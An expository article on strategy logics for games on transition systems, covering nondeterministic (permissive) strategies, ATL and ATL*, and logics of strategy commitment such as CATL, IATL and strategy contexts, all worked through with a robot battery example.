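# Strategy logics in which a strategy permits a set of actions at each state

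## Games on transition systems and strategies that permit several actions

A strategy logic is a formal language for stating what the players of a game can bring about and which strategies they need to do so. Computer scientists use strategy logics to specify and check systems that run indefinitely in environments they do not control, such as robots, communication protocols and machine controllers. The players are the system and its environment, and a requirement on the system is expressed as a statement about the infinite runs of the game.

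A strategy is usually a rule that gives one action for each situation, but it can also give a set of actions and let the player take any of them. *Nondeterministic Strategies and their Refinement in Strategy Logic*, by De Giacomo, Maubert and Murano, calls this a nondeterministic strategy. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, by Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), mostly uses the name multi-strategy. The idea is older than the logics. Research in supervisory control, a branch of control theory that goes back to Ramadge and Wonham in the 1980s, already sought controllers that exclude bad behaviour and allow as much of the rest as possible. Strategy Logic, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced for two players and Mogavero and colleagues extended to many, has variables for strategies, but only for those that give one action at a time. Several later logics remove this restriction.

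### Transition systems and concurrent game structures

A transition system is a triple $(S, R, \ell)$, where $S$ is a set of states, the relation $R \subseteq S \times S$ contains $(s, s')$ when the system can step from $s$ to $s'$, and $\ell(s)$ is the set of atomic propositions, or basic facts, true at $s$. Every state has at least one step out of it, so a run can always continue. When several steps leave the same state, the system takes one of them, but the triple does not specify who chooses which one.

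For a system that interacts with an environment this is a serious gap, and Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), filled it with the concurrent game structure. In lightly adapted notation it is a tuple $(Agt, S, Act, e, \delta, \ell)$ with these parts:

- $Agt$, $S$ and $Act$ are finite sets of players, states and actions, and $\ell$ labels the states as before;
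- $e(s, a)$ is the nonempty set of actions available to player $a$ at state $s$;
- $\delta(s, c)$ is the next state when the players at $s$ make the joint choice $c$, which has one available action $c_a$ for each player $a$.

In each round, all players choose an action at the same time, and their choices together determine the next state, without any element of chance. With a single player, the structure is a transition system. A turn-based game, such as chess, is the special case in which only one player at each state has more than one action. The papers differ slightly on which actions are available. Griffith and Gunter, in *Strategy Logic extended with Refinement, CGS, and Nondeterminism*, use the function $e$ to limit each player's actions, while De Giacomo and colleagues omit it and let every player choose any action at any state.

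An example by Alur and colleagues shows that a game structure contains information that a transition system leaves out. A process controls a variable $x$, which it can switch from false to true, and the environment controls a variable $y$. In one version of the game, the environment picks the new value of $y$ without knowing the new value of $x$. In another, it can make $y$ depend on the new $x$. The same infinite sequences of states are possible in both versions, so they look alike as transition systems. But the environment can guarantee that $x$ and $y$ stay equal for ever only if it can react to the new $x$.

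### The battery game

A robot runs on a battery with three states, High, Low and Flat. In every round the robot chooses rest or work and the weather chooses mild or harsh. Every action is available in every state.

| State | Robot's action | Next state if mild | Next state if harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | rest | High | High |
| High | work | Low | Low |
| Low | rest | High | High |
| Low | work | Low | Flat |
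| Flat | rest or work | Flat | Flat |

The weather makes a difference only when the robot works on a low battery. The proposition *high* is true only at High, *low* only at Low, and *flat* only at Flat.

### Histories, strategies and outcomes

A play is an infinite sequence of states $s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ in which some joint choice leads from each state to the next. A history $h$ is a nonempty finite prefix of a play, and $last(h)$ is its last state. Histories contain only states, not actions. If the battery has gone from High to Low, the history is the same whether the day was mild or harsh, so the robot's next action cannot depend on which kind of day it was.

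A nondeterministic strategy for player $a$ is a function

$$\sigma : Hist \to 2^{Act} \setminus \{\emptyset\}, \qquad \sigma(h) \subseteq e(last(h), a).$$

After every history, the strategy permits a nonempty set of the actions available there, so the player always has an action to take. The player may take any permitted action, and may take a different one the next time.

A strategy is deterministic if $\sigma(h)$ has exactly one element for every $h$. It is memoryless, or positional, if $\sigma(h) = \sigma(h')$ whenever $last(h) = last(h')$, so that the permitted actions depend only on the current state. For the robot, a deterministic memoryless strategy picks one of two actions at each of three states, so there are $2^3 = 8$ of them. A nondeterministic memoryless strategy picks one of the three nonempty sets {rest}, {work} and {rest, work} at each state, so there are $3^3 = 27$, including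 the 8 deterministic ones. There are infinitely many strategies that use the whole history.

Next come the plays that a strategy leaves possible. Let $A$ be a group of players, each with a strategy $\sigma_a$. The outcomes from state $s$ are

$$out(s, \sigma_A) = \{ s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots \mid s_0 = s \text{ and for every } i \text{ there is a joint choice } c \text{ with } s_{i+1} = \delta(s_i, c) \text{ and } c_a \in \sigma_a(s_0 \dots s_i) \text{ for all } a \in A \}.$$

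Players in $A$ follow their strategies, and the other players may take any available action. If every player has a deterministic strategy, there is exactly one outcome from $s$, but nondeterministic strategies can allow many outcomes even when every player has a strategy.

Take the strategy for the robot that permits both actions at High and only rest at Low. (At Flat it may permit anything; let it permit both.) Call it the cautious strategy. From High, rest leads back to High and work leads to Low; from Low the robot must rest, and the battery returns to High in any weather. The outcomes from High are therefore exactly the infinite sequences of High and Low that begin with High and never contain two Lows in a row. Three of them are

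- High, High, High, High, …
- High, Low, High, Low, …
- High, High, Low, High, High, Low, …

and there are uncountably many more. Their finite beginnings are easy to count. One that ends in High can continue in two ways and one that ends in Low in only one, so there are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 beginnings of length one to five, the Fibonacci numbers.

The cautious strategy is safe whatever the weather, because the battery can enter Flat only if the robot works at Low, and the strategy forbids that. But the strategy also allows the robot to rest for ever, since the sequence High, High, High, … is one of its outcomes. Griffith and Gunter build outcomes one step at a time, and an infinite sequence counts as an outcome if all its finite beginnings do. So any strategy that permits the robot to rest again, however many times it has already rested, also permits it to rest for ever.

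A strategy with memory can fix this. Suppose the robot acts as before, except that it must work after any history ending in High, High. Then any three consecutive states of an outcome include a Low, and the robot still has some choice about when to work. No memoryless strategy achieves both, because a memoryless strategy that permits rest at High permits it on every visit to High.

Of the robot's 27 memoryless strategies, 15 keep the battery from going flat when play starts at High, and 9 do so when it starts at Low. The 9 are those that permit only rest at Low. The other 6 of the 15 permit work at Low, but play never reaches Low from High because they permit only rest at High. Whether these 6 should count as strict or lax depends on how one compares strategies. One strategy refines another if after every history it permits only actions that the other permits, so what the 6 permit at Low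 affects which strategies they refine. Their choice at Low makes no difference if one compares only the plays that occur from High.

### Temporal operators, path quantifiers and objectives

These logics use the operators of temporal logic to state requirements on plays. A formula built with these operators is true or false at a position $i$ of a play.

| Formula | Reading | True at position $i$ when |
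|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ is true at position $i+1$ |
| $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at some position $j \geq i$, and $\varphi$ at every position from $i$ to $j-1$ |
| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at some position $j \geq i$ |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at every position $j \geq i$ |

Next and until are the only basic temporal operators. $F\varphi$ abbreviates $true\, U\, \varphi$, and $G\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg F \neg\varphi$. The present counts as part of the future, so $F\,low$ is true if the battery is low now.

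A path quantifier turns a statement about one play into a statement about many. $E\psi$ is true when some outcome of the strategies now in use satisfies $\psi$, and $A\psi$ when all outcomes do; $A\psi$ is the same as $\neg E \neg\psi$. If no player has committed to a strategy, the two range over all plays from the current state. (Alur and colleagues put a third quantifier beside them, which ranges over what a chosen coalition can force.)

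With the cautious strategy in use at High, $A\,G\,\neg flat$ is true, so the battery never goes flat. The formula $A\,F\,low$ is false because the robot may rest forever, but $E\,F\,low$ is true. The nested formula $A\,G\,E\,F\,low$ is also true at High. It means that at every moment of every outcome there is still a way to reach Low, so the robot always has the opportunity to work, even if it never does. Without the strategy, $E\,F\,flat$ is true, since the robot can work twice and meet harsh weather the second time.

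De Giacomo and colleagues evaluate formulas after a history rather than at a state. Strategies can have memory, so two histories that end in the same state may have different continuations under the strategy in use. Griffith and Gunter prove that the last state is enough to evaluate a closed formula, one whose truth does not depend on strategies fixed outside it.

An objective is the set of plays that a player wants. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) defines the usual objectives using the set $occ(\rho)$ of states that occur in a play $\rho$ and the set $inf(\rho)$ of states that occur in $\rho$ infinitely often. Let $T$ be a set of states and $p$ a proposition true exactly at the states in $T$.

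| Objective | Plays $\rho$ in the objective | Formula | Battery game | Outcomes of the cautious strategy from High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $occ(\rho) \cap T = \emptyset$ | $G\neg p$ | never Flat | all satisfy it |
| Reachability | $occ(\rho) \cap T \neq \emptyset$ | $F p$ | Low at some time | some do |
| Repeated reachability | $inf(\rho) \cap T \neq \emptyset$ | $G F p$ | Low again and again | some do |

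Repeated reachability is usually called a Büchi objective. Bhaduri specifies a safety objective by the states to avoid, whereas *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) specify the same objective by the states in which the play must remain.

A winning strategy is one all of whose outcomes satisfy the objective, and the states from which a player has one form that player's winning region. For the objective of avoiding Flat, the robot's winning region is {High, Low} and the cautious strategy wins from both states. For reaching Low again and again the region is the same, but the cautious strategy does not win; working at High and resting at Low does. (The battery becomes low only through work, so a play that keeps returning to Low is one in which the robot keeps working.)

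Permitted sets work well for safety objectives because a play that violates one does so at a definite step, and a strategy can forbid the action that leads there. A play that never reaches Low has no such step, because each rest along the way is harmless on its own.

### Why permit more than one action

A strategy that leaves choices open is easier to adapt when new requirements arrive. Suppose an engineer has settled on the cautious strategy and then learns that the robot must also keep working. The engineer can forbid rest at High, or forbid only the second rest in a row, without solving the safety problem again, because every outcome of the narrower strategy is also an outcome of the cautious one and therefore safe. Always resting is just as safe, but that strategy permits only one action at each state, so it can't be narrowed. De Giacomo and colleagues have this order of work in mind,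 with safety first and then a goal to reach.

Bouyer and colleagues also want to combine strategies made for different objectives, which would let engineers solve a large problem in parts. The obvious way is to permit after each history $h$ only the actions that both strategies permit, $\sigma(h) \cap \tau(h)$. If this set is never empty, every outcome of the combination is an outcome of both $\sigma$ and $\tau$, so it satisfies everything that either strategy guarantees. But the set can be empty. For example, if the cautious strategy is combined with one that permits only work at Low, no action remains at Low. Larger permitted sets make an empty intersection less likely, which is another reason to want them.

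Actions can also fail at the moment of use. Bouyer and colleagues mention imprecise timing and actions that are briefly disabled. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) describe a robot that moves between four locations and may find a second robot in its way when it goes east. The robot must reach its target in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, so an ordinary synthesis method, which looks for the best strategy, returns that route. Going east first and then south takes 5 on average. A strategy can therefore permit both directions at the start and still meet the requirement, as long as it fixes the later moves suitably. If the way south closes, the robot can go east without a new plan. The robot in the battery game has a similar choice at High but not at Low, where resting is the only safe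 action.

The third use of nondeterministic strategies is to describe what the other players might do. An environment, for example, seldom follows a rule that determines its every move. In the battery game, a strategy for the weather that permits only mild at Low and both actions elsewhere describes a climate in which the robot can work all the time. De Giacomo and colleagues point to two established problems in which the environment's freedom matters. One is synthesis with reactive environments, where the environment itself may use nondeterministic strategies. The other is module checking, which asks whether a system meets its specification however the environment restricts its own choices.

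Some requirements can be met only by a strategy that permits several actions at some state. An example is $E\,G\,high \wedge E\,F\,low$, which requires that, starting from High, one outcome stays there for ever and another reaches Low. The cautious strategy satisfies this requirement. No deterministic strategy for the robot can, because the robot's action alone, not the weather, determines the next state at High. A deterministic strategy either keeps the battery at High for ever, so no outcome reaches Low, or moves it to Low at some point, so no outcome stays at High.

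### Permitted sets and probabilities

A permitted set contains the allowed actions without giving them probabilities. The set {rest, work} does not specify how often the robot works, so a robot that never works complies with it. A randomised strategy instead gives each action a probability after each history, and its support is the set of actions with probability above zero.

Suppose the robot follows the cautious strategy and tosses a fair coin at High to decide between rest and work. The chance that it rests $n$ times in a row is $2^{-n}$, so with probability 1 it returns to Low infinitely often. Suppose instead that it works with probability 1/2 on its first decision after arriving at High, 1/4 on the next, then 1/8, and so on. The chance that it never leaves High again is $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac78 \cdots$, about 0.29. This chance is the same each time it returns to High, so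 with probability 1 the robot eventually stops working for good. The permitted actions after every history are the same in both cases, so they do not determine whether the robot keeps returning to Low.

Randomising can also win games that no deterministic strategy can win. In an example by Anand and colleagues, two robots move through a grid at the same time, each clockwise or anticlockwise, and the first must reach a green cell while the second is not in one. The second can always prevent this if the first chooses its direction by a deterministic rule, but the first succeeds with probability 1 if it gives both directions a fixed positive probability. Permitting both directions is not enough, because a robot that always goes clockwise complies and can fail for ever.

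*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these two standards. A strategy wins surely if every outcome satisfies the objective, and almost surely if the outcomes that satisfy it have total probability 1. The fair coin makes the robot return to Low almost surely but not surely, because resting forever is still a possible outcome, with probability zero. The term in the title can mislead here, because in game theory an "admissible strategy" is often an undominated one, rather than one that keeps to permitted actions. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and better against something.

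A strategy can also combine sets of actions with probabilities. Dräger and colleagues define a deterministic multi-strategy, which fixes one set of permitted actions for each state. This is a memoryless nondeterministic strategy, and "deterministic" means only that the set is not chosen at random. Their randomised multi-strategies do choose the set at random. In one example, a robot is allowed to go either east or south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3, and only east with probability 0.2. The robot can choose in any way when both directions are allowed, so it follows the strategy as long as its overall probability of going east is between 0.2 and 0.7.

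## Alternating-time temporal logic and what becomes of a chosen strategy

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express what a group of players can guarantee. Alur and colleagues designed it because the older branching-time logic CTL has only the path quantifiers E and A, which can't express that a particular player is able to bring a property about. Their example is a protocol for processors that share memory. An earlier verification had ruled out deadlock with a CTL formula that is true if, at every moment, it is still possible for processor $a$ to read at some point and to write at some point. This formula is true even if $a$ gets access only when all the other processors help. The corresponding ATL formula is true only if $a$ can get access whatever the others do.

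### Syntax and truth

A coalition $B$ is any set of players. ATL has atomic propositions, the Boolean connectives and three operators, $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\varphi$, $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle G\varphi$ and $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle \varphi\, U\, \psi$, where $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ means "the players in $B$ can guarantee that". The strategies are deterministic and may depend on the whole history. Let $f_B$ assign one such strategy to each player in $B$.

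- $s \models \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\varphi$ if there is an $f_B$ such that $s_1 \models \varphi$ for every play $s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ in $out(s, f_B)$.
- $s \models \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle G\varphi$ if there is an $f_B$ such that $s_i \models \varphi$ for every such play and every $i \geq 0$.
- $s \models \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle \varphi\, U\, \psi$ if there is an $f_B$ such that every such play has a position $i$ with $s_i \models \psi$ and $s_j \models \varphi$ for all $j < i$.

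In the battery game, $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\,\neg flat$ and $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle F\,low$ are both true at High. $\langle\langle weather\rangle\rangle F\,low$ is false there because the robot can rest forever. $\langle\langle robot, weather\rangle\rangle F\,flat$ is true because the two together can drain the battery. A coalition of all players can produce any play, so $\langle\langle robot, weather\rangle\rangle$ means the same as E. The empty coalition can guarantee only what happens on every play, so $\langle\langle\emptyset\rangle\rangle$ means the same as A.

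A coalition may be unable to guarantee an outcome even when its opponents cannot prevent it. Alur and colleagues give a game in which two players each pick 1 or 2, and $p$ is true in the next state exactly when the numbers match. Player 1 cannot guarantee $p$, and player 2 cannot guarantee $\neg p$, because each must choose without knowing the other's number. In turn-based games, one side always has a winning strategy.

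ATL does not allow a negation between $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ and the temporal operator, so $G$ can no longer abbreviate $\neg F\neg$ and needs its own clause. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2007) proved in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that, even with $G$, no ATL formula expresses "$B$ can guarantee that $\psi$ stays true until a moment when $\varphi$ is true as well, or for ever if that moment never comes". CTL can express the same condition with its existing operators.

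ATL* removes the restriction. After $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ it allows any combination $\psi$ of temporal operators and connectives, and $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle\psi$ is true at $s$ if some $f_B$ makes $\psi$ true on every play in $out(s, f_B)$. For example,

$$\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle (G F\, low \,\wedge\, G F (high \wedge X\,high))$$

requires the robot to reach Low again and again and also to take a rest at High again and again. It is true at High: the robot rests once at High, then works, then rests at Low, and repeats. This takes memory, because a deterministic memoryless strategy that rests at High once rests there for ever. For ATL, as Alur and colleagues point out, memoryless strategies are always enough. ATL* needs memory, though on a finite structure a finite amount is sufficient.

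### Two kinds of model

The definitions above use concurrent game structures, where a player picks an action. Alur and colleagues first presented ATL in 1997 using a different model, the alternating transition system, in which a player picks a set of possible next states. For every combination of choices, the chosen sets must have exactly one state in common, and the play moves to that state.

The battery game converts easily. At Low the choices are as follows.

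| | Mild: {High, Low} | Harsh: {High, Flat} |
|---|---|---|
| Rest: {High} | High | High |
| Work: {Low, Flat} | Low | Flat |

Each set of this kind contains the states that one action can lead to, so it differs from a set of permitted actions. When the robot chooses {Low, Flat}, it picks one action, and the weather determines which of the two states follows. If a strategy permitted both rest and work, the robot would still have two sets to choose from, {High} and {Low, Flat}.

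The conversion loses some information. At High, mild and harsh have the same effect, so both become the set {High, Low}, and the weather has only one choice there. A strategy that permits only mild at High then becomes the same as one that permits both. This doesn't affect ATL, but it does affect any logic that compares strategies by the actions they permit.

Other games need extra states. In the matching game, suppose there are only two possible next states, one where $p$ is true and one where it is false. Whichever number a player picks, both states remain possible, so the intersection of the two players' sets always contains both. Splitting each state into two copies, one for each way of reaching it, solves this. Laroussinie and colleagues show that such a translation always exists. It preserves what every coalition can force at every step (a relation called alternating bisimulation),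 and it takes cubic time if the game structure lists its transitions in a table. Translating back to a table can take exponential time, because the table needs an entry for every joint choice.

### Permitted sets add nothing to guarantees

ATL's strategies give one action at a time. A short proof shows that coalitions could not guarantee more with nondeterministic strategies.

If the players in $B$ can guarantee a set of plays $\Lambda$ from a state $s$ with nondeterministic strategies, they can also do so with deterministic ones. Let $\sigma_B$ be nondeterministic strategies with $out(s, \sigma_B) \subseteq \Lambda$. Fix an order on the finitely many actions, and for each player $a$ in $B$ and each history $h$ let $f_a(h)$ be the first action in $\sigma_a(h)$, which exists because permitted sets are nonempty. In any play $s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ in $out(s, f_B)$, each step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$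 comes from a joint choice in which every player $a$ in $B$ takes the action $f_a(s_0 \dots s_i)$. That action belongs to $\sigma_a(s_0 \dots s_i)$, so $\sigma_B$ allows the same joint choice. The play is therefore in $out(s, \sigma_B)$, and hence in $\Lambda$. If the strategies in $\sigma_B$ are memoryless, so are those in $f_B$.

The converse holds because a deterministic strategy is a special case of a nondeterministic one. Every formula of ATL and ATL* therefore has the same truth value under both readings of $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$. For nested formulas, one applies the argument to the innermost operators first and works outwards. This works because, in ATL, whether a nested formula is true at a state does not depend on the strategy that the play has followed so far, so the set $\Lambda$ of plays that satisfy $\psi$ is the same for $\sigma_B$ as for $f_B$.

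A deterministic selection has fewer outcomes, so it can fail a requirement that certain outcomes exist. Neither ATL nor ATL* can express such requirements about a chosen strategy, because $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ always combines "there are strategies" with "on all their outcomes". Alur and colleagues also describe a game logic that separates the two. Its quantifier $\exists\exists B$ means only that the players in $B$ have strategies, and E and A then range over the outcomes of those strategies. They show that a formula such as $\exists\exists B\,(E\,G\,p \wedge E\,G\,q)$ has no equivalent in ATL*.

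The strategies in this game logic are still deterministic, so $\exists\exists robot\,(E\,G\,high \wedge E\,F\,low)$ is false at High. As before, only a nondeterministic strategy, such as the cautious one, meets this requirement.

Requiring one outcome, however, does not make permitted sets necessary. If some outcome $\pi$ of $\sigma_B$ satisfies $\psi$, let $f_B$ follow the actions that produce $\pi$ as long as the history is a beginning of $\pi$, and choose any permitted action otherwise. Then $\pi$ is an outcome of $f_B$, and $f_B$ guarantees everything that $\sigma_B$ does. Permitted sets can therefore make a difference only when a formula requires two or more outcomes. Even then they may not be needed, because the opponents' choices can produce the different outcomes. At Low, for example, $\exists\exists robot\,(E\,X\,low \wedge E\,X\,flat)$ is true with the single action work, since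 the weather determines which of the two states comes next.

### Computing the winning region and the permitted actions

Alur and colleagues find the states where an ATL formula is true by evaluating its subformulas from the inside out. For a set $Z$ of states, let $Pre(B, Z)$ be the set of states from which the players in $B$ can choose actions that bring the play into $Z$ at the next step, whatever the others do. If $[\varphi]$ is the set of states where $\varphi$ is true, then $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle X\varphi$ is true exactly at the states in $Pre(B, [\varphi])$.

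For $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle G\varphi$ the algorithm starts with every state that satisfies $\varphi$ and removes those from which $B$ can't keep the play inside:

$$Z_0 = [\varphi], \qquad Z_{i+1} = [\varphi] \cap Pre(B, Z_i).$$

The iteration stops when $Z_{i+1} = Z_i$, which must happen because the sets only shrink and there are finitely many states. The result is a greatest fixed point, the largest set of $\varphi$-states in which $B$ can keep the play forever.

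For "never Flat", $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\,\neg flat$, the starting set is $Z_0 = \{High, Low\}$. The robot can rest in either state, which leads to High, so both states are in $Pre(robot, Z_0)$ and $Z_1 = Z_0$. The algorithm stops, and the winning region is {High, Low}. For $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\,low$, the algorithm starts with {Low}. The robot can force Low at the next step only from High, which is not in the starting set, so $Z_1$ is empty and the formula is false everywhere.

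At each state in the winning region, the strategy permits every action that keeps the play in the region whatever the weather.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | rest | High | yes |
| High | work | Low | yes |
| Low | rest | High | yes |
| Low | work | Low, Flat | no |

This is the cautious strategy, and it permits as many actions as it safely can. If the robot takes an action that the table does not permit, the weather can move play to a state where the robot has no winning strategy. No winning strategy therefore permits such an action at a history that can occur.

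Reading off the actions takes more care when the coalition has several players. Suppose two robots are safe if both go left or both go right, and crash otherwise. Each direction is part of some safe joint choice, but if each robot is permitted both directions, they can crash. Permitted sets for individual players can't express "the same direction as the other robot", so the strategy has to fix a direction for at least one robot, and the other must then go the same way.

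For $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle \varphi\, U\, \psi$ the algorithm works in the other direction, starting with the states in $[\psi]$ and repeatedly adding states from $[\varphi]$ from which $B$ can force the play into the set collected so far. For $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle F\,low$ it starts with Low, adds High, from which the robot can reach Low by working, and then stops. The winning region is again {High, Low}, but staying inside it is no longer enough, since the robot could rest at High forever and never reach Low. The robot needs an action that leads to a state the algorithm added earlier, so at High it must work.

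The computation takes time proportional to $m \cdot \ell$, where $m$ is the number of transitions and $\ell$ the length of the formula. But there is a transition for each joint choice, so $m$ can be exponential in the number of players. Laroussinie and colleagues show that the problem is complete for $\Delta_3^P$, a class that contains NP, when the transitions are described by Boolean formulas instead of a table. Model checking for ATL* is much harder. It is complete for doubly exponential time, although it is polynomial for formulas of bounded length.

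### A strategy that the next operator discards

Because the algorithm works from the inside out, it treats a nested formula as a plain set of states. Consider

$$\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle G\, \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, low,$$

which appears to say that the robot can always keep the ability to reach Low next. The inner formula is true only at High, where the robot can work. The outer formula then asks whether the robot can keep the battery at High for ever, and it can do so by resting. So the whole formula is true at High.

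The strategy that makes the outer part true always rests, while the one that makes the inner part true works. The robot can't follow both, but ATL doesn't require it to, because each $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ starts a new choice of strategies and those chosen for an outer operator no longer apply. As soon as the robot works, the battery is at Low, and from there the robot can't guarantee Low at the next step. It therefore keeps its ability to reach Low only if it never works.

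Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, discuss the same pattern using an agent who wants access to a shared resource whenever she needs it. They do not regard the ATL reading as wrong. It treats a strategy as an intention that the agent may drop at the next decision, much as the second quantifier in $\exists x\,(x = 1 \wedge \exists x\; x = 0)$ rebinds $x$ in ordinary logic. But in game theory a strategy is a plan for all future situations. An installed controller is also a strategy that nobody revises during play. For such cases, a formula should be evaluated with the strategy still in force.

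### Four ways to keep a commitment

The earliest of the four proposals here gives strategies names. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, added to ATL an operator $C_i(\sigma, \varphi)$, which means "if player $i$ committed to strategy $\sigma$, then $\varphi$ would be true". They called the logic CATL, for counterfactual or commitment ATL. Its strategies are memoryless. For a structure $M$, let $M \dagger_i \sigma$ be the structure that remains when player $i$ has only the action $\sigma(s)$ at each state $s$. Then

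$$M, s \models C_i(\sigma, \varphi) \quad\text{if}\quad M \dagger_i \sigma,\, s \models \varphi.$$

The reduced structure keeps all the states and loses only transitions. The formula $\varphi$ cannot contain names of other strategies for player $i$, because the reduced structure may no longer have the actions they require.

Once the robot commits to a strategy, the nested formula is false at High, whichever strategy it chose. The robot has only one action at each state of the reduced structure, so both operators can use only that strategy. If the robot rests at High, the next state isn't Low and the inner formula fails immediately. If it works at High, play moves to Low. From there, rest leads to High and work may lead to Flat, so the inner formula fails one step later.

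It is still true in CATL without a commitment, since the operator $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ works as in ATL. As a result, saying that a player can guarantee $\varphi$ is not equivalent to saying that $\varphi$ would be true after the player committed to one of their strategies. Van der Hoek and colleagues show this with an agent who can either do nothing or die. Before committing, the agent can choose whether to be alive or dead at the next step, but committing to either strategy removes that choice.

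A commitment can also increase what the other players can do. In another of their examples, three agents handle a cargo that has to go by rocket from London to Paris. Agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee its arrival on their own, but can if agent 1 commits to doing nothing. In the battery game, if the weather commits to always being mild and the robot commits to always working, the battery goes to Low and stays there, and the nested formula is true at High after all.

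#### Irrevocable strategies

Ågotnes and colleagues make commitment part of $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle$ itself. In their logic IATL, whose strategies are memoryless, the clause for $G$ is

$$M, s \models \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle G\varphi \quad\text{if for some } f_B,\quad M \dagger f_B,\, s_i \models \varphi$$

for every play $s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ in $out(s, f_B)$ and every $i \geq 0$. Here $M \dagger f_B$ fixes the actions of all players in $B$, and the clauses for $X$ and $U$ change in the same way. The only difference from ATL is that $\varphi$ is evaluated in $M \dagger f_B$ instead of $M$. By the reasoning just given for CATL, the nested formula is false at High.

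Memory now matters even for formulas that contain only simple operators. The formula $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, low$ is true at High in ATL, because the robot can rest first and then work. It is false in IATL, because a memoryless strategy can't do both at High. A second logic, MIATL, allows strategies with memory by unfolding the structure into a tree with a separate state for each history and then applying the IATL clauses. The formula is true in MIATL. The formula about always keeping the ability is still false, because even with memory the robot can't guarantee Low from Low.

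When strategies are irrevocable, players' abilities can also differ between structures that satisfy the same ATL formulas. Ågotnes and colleagues compare two such structures, which differ only in that one has two copies of a certain state and the other has one. Player 2 chooses which copy comes next, and at the copies player 1 decides whether $p$ will be true. With two copies, player 1 can commit to making $p$ true after one and false after the other, so player 2 can then choose the result. With one copy, player 1 has to commit to a single action and player 2 has no influence. ATL therefore cannot express player 2's ability to choose whether $p$ will be true once player 1 has committed to a strategy.

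#### Strategy contexts

In the approach of Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, a player keeps a strategy until an operator names that player again. They evaluate formulas in a context $f$, which records the strategies now in force, possibly for only some of the players. Their quantifier $\langle\cdot B\cdot\rangle$ has the clause

$$h \models_f \langle\cdot B\cdot\rangle\psi \quad\text{if for some } g_B,\quad \pi \models_{g_B \circ f} \psi \;\text{ for every } \pi \in out(h, g_B \circ f).$$

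Here $h$ is the history so far and the outcomes are its continuations. In the combined context $g_B \circ f$, the players in $B$ follow their new strategies and everyone else keeps any strategy they already had. (The logic also has operators that drop strategies from the context without choosing new ones.)

The nested formula, now written $\langle\cdot robot\cdot\rangle G\, \langle\cdot robot\cdot\rangle X\, low$, is true at High, as in ATL, because the inner quantifier includes the robot and so replaces its strategy. If the inner quantifier has the empty coalition instead, as in $\langle\cdot\emptyset\cdot\rangle X\, low$, the robot keeps its first strategy and the whole formula is false.

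The difference from ATL appears when the inner quantifier names someone else. At Low, take

$$\langle\cdot robot\cdot\rangle (\langle\cdot weather\cdot\rangle X\, low \,\wedge\, \langle\cdot weather\cdot\rangle X\, flat),$$

which says that the robot can act so that the weather decides between Low and Flat. This is true, because the robot can work. The ATL* formula of the same shape is false, since the robot's choice to work no longer applies when one asks what the weather can do, and the robot might rest. Laroussinie and Markey's own example is a server that must never let two clients use a resource at the same time and must also leave each client a way to get access. The server's policy has to remain in force while one asks what each client can do.

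This extra expressive power increases computational complexity. Model checking is complete for $k$-fold exponential time when the formula has $k$ nested strategy quantifiers, and complete for polynomial space when only memoryless strategies are allowed. Whether a formula is true in some structure is undecidable in general, but decidable for turn-based games.

#### Commitments for one step

Herzig, Lorini and Walther, in *Reasoning about actions meets strategic logics*, use shorter commitments. In their logic ATLEA, the path quantifier carries a list $\kappa$ that assigns actions to some of the players at the current state, such as $robot \mapsto rest$. Their clause is

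$$s \models \langle\langle B\rangle\rangle_{\kappa}\,\psi \quad\text{if for some } f_B \text{ and all } f_{\bar B} \text{ that agree with } \kappa \text{ at } s,\quad \pi \models \psi,$$

where $\bar B$ is the set of players outside $B$ and $\pi$ is the one play that all these strategies together produce. The list can bind members of the coalition as well as their opponents. If it is empty, $\langle\langle B\rangle\rangle_{\kappa}$ is the ATL operator.

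At High, $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle_{robot \mapsto rest}\, X\, low$ is false, while $\langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle_{robot \mapsto rest}\, G\, \langle\langle robot\rangle\rangle X\, low$ is true. The outer operator commits the robot to resting, but the inner operator has no list of commitments, so the robot is no longer bound to rest when the inner formula is evaluated. Deciding whether an ATLEA formula is satisfiable takes exponential time in the worst case, as it does for ATL.

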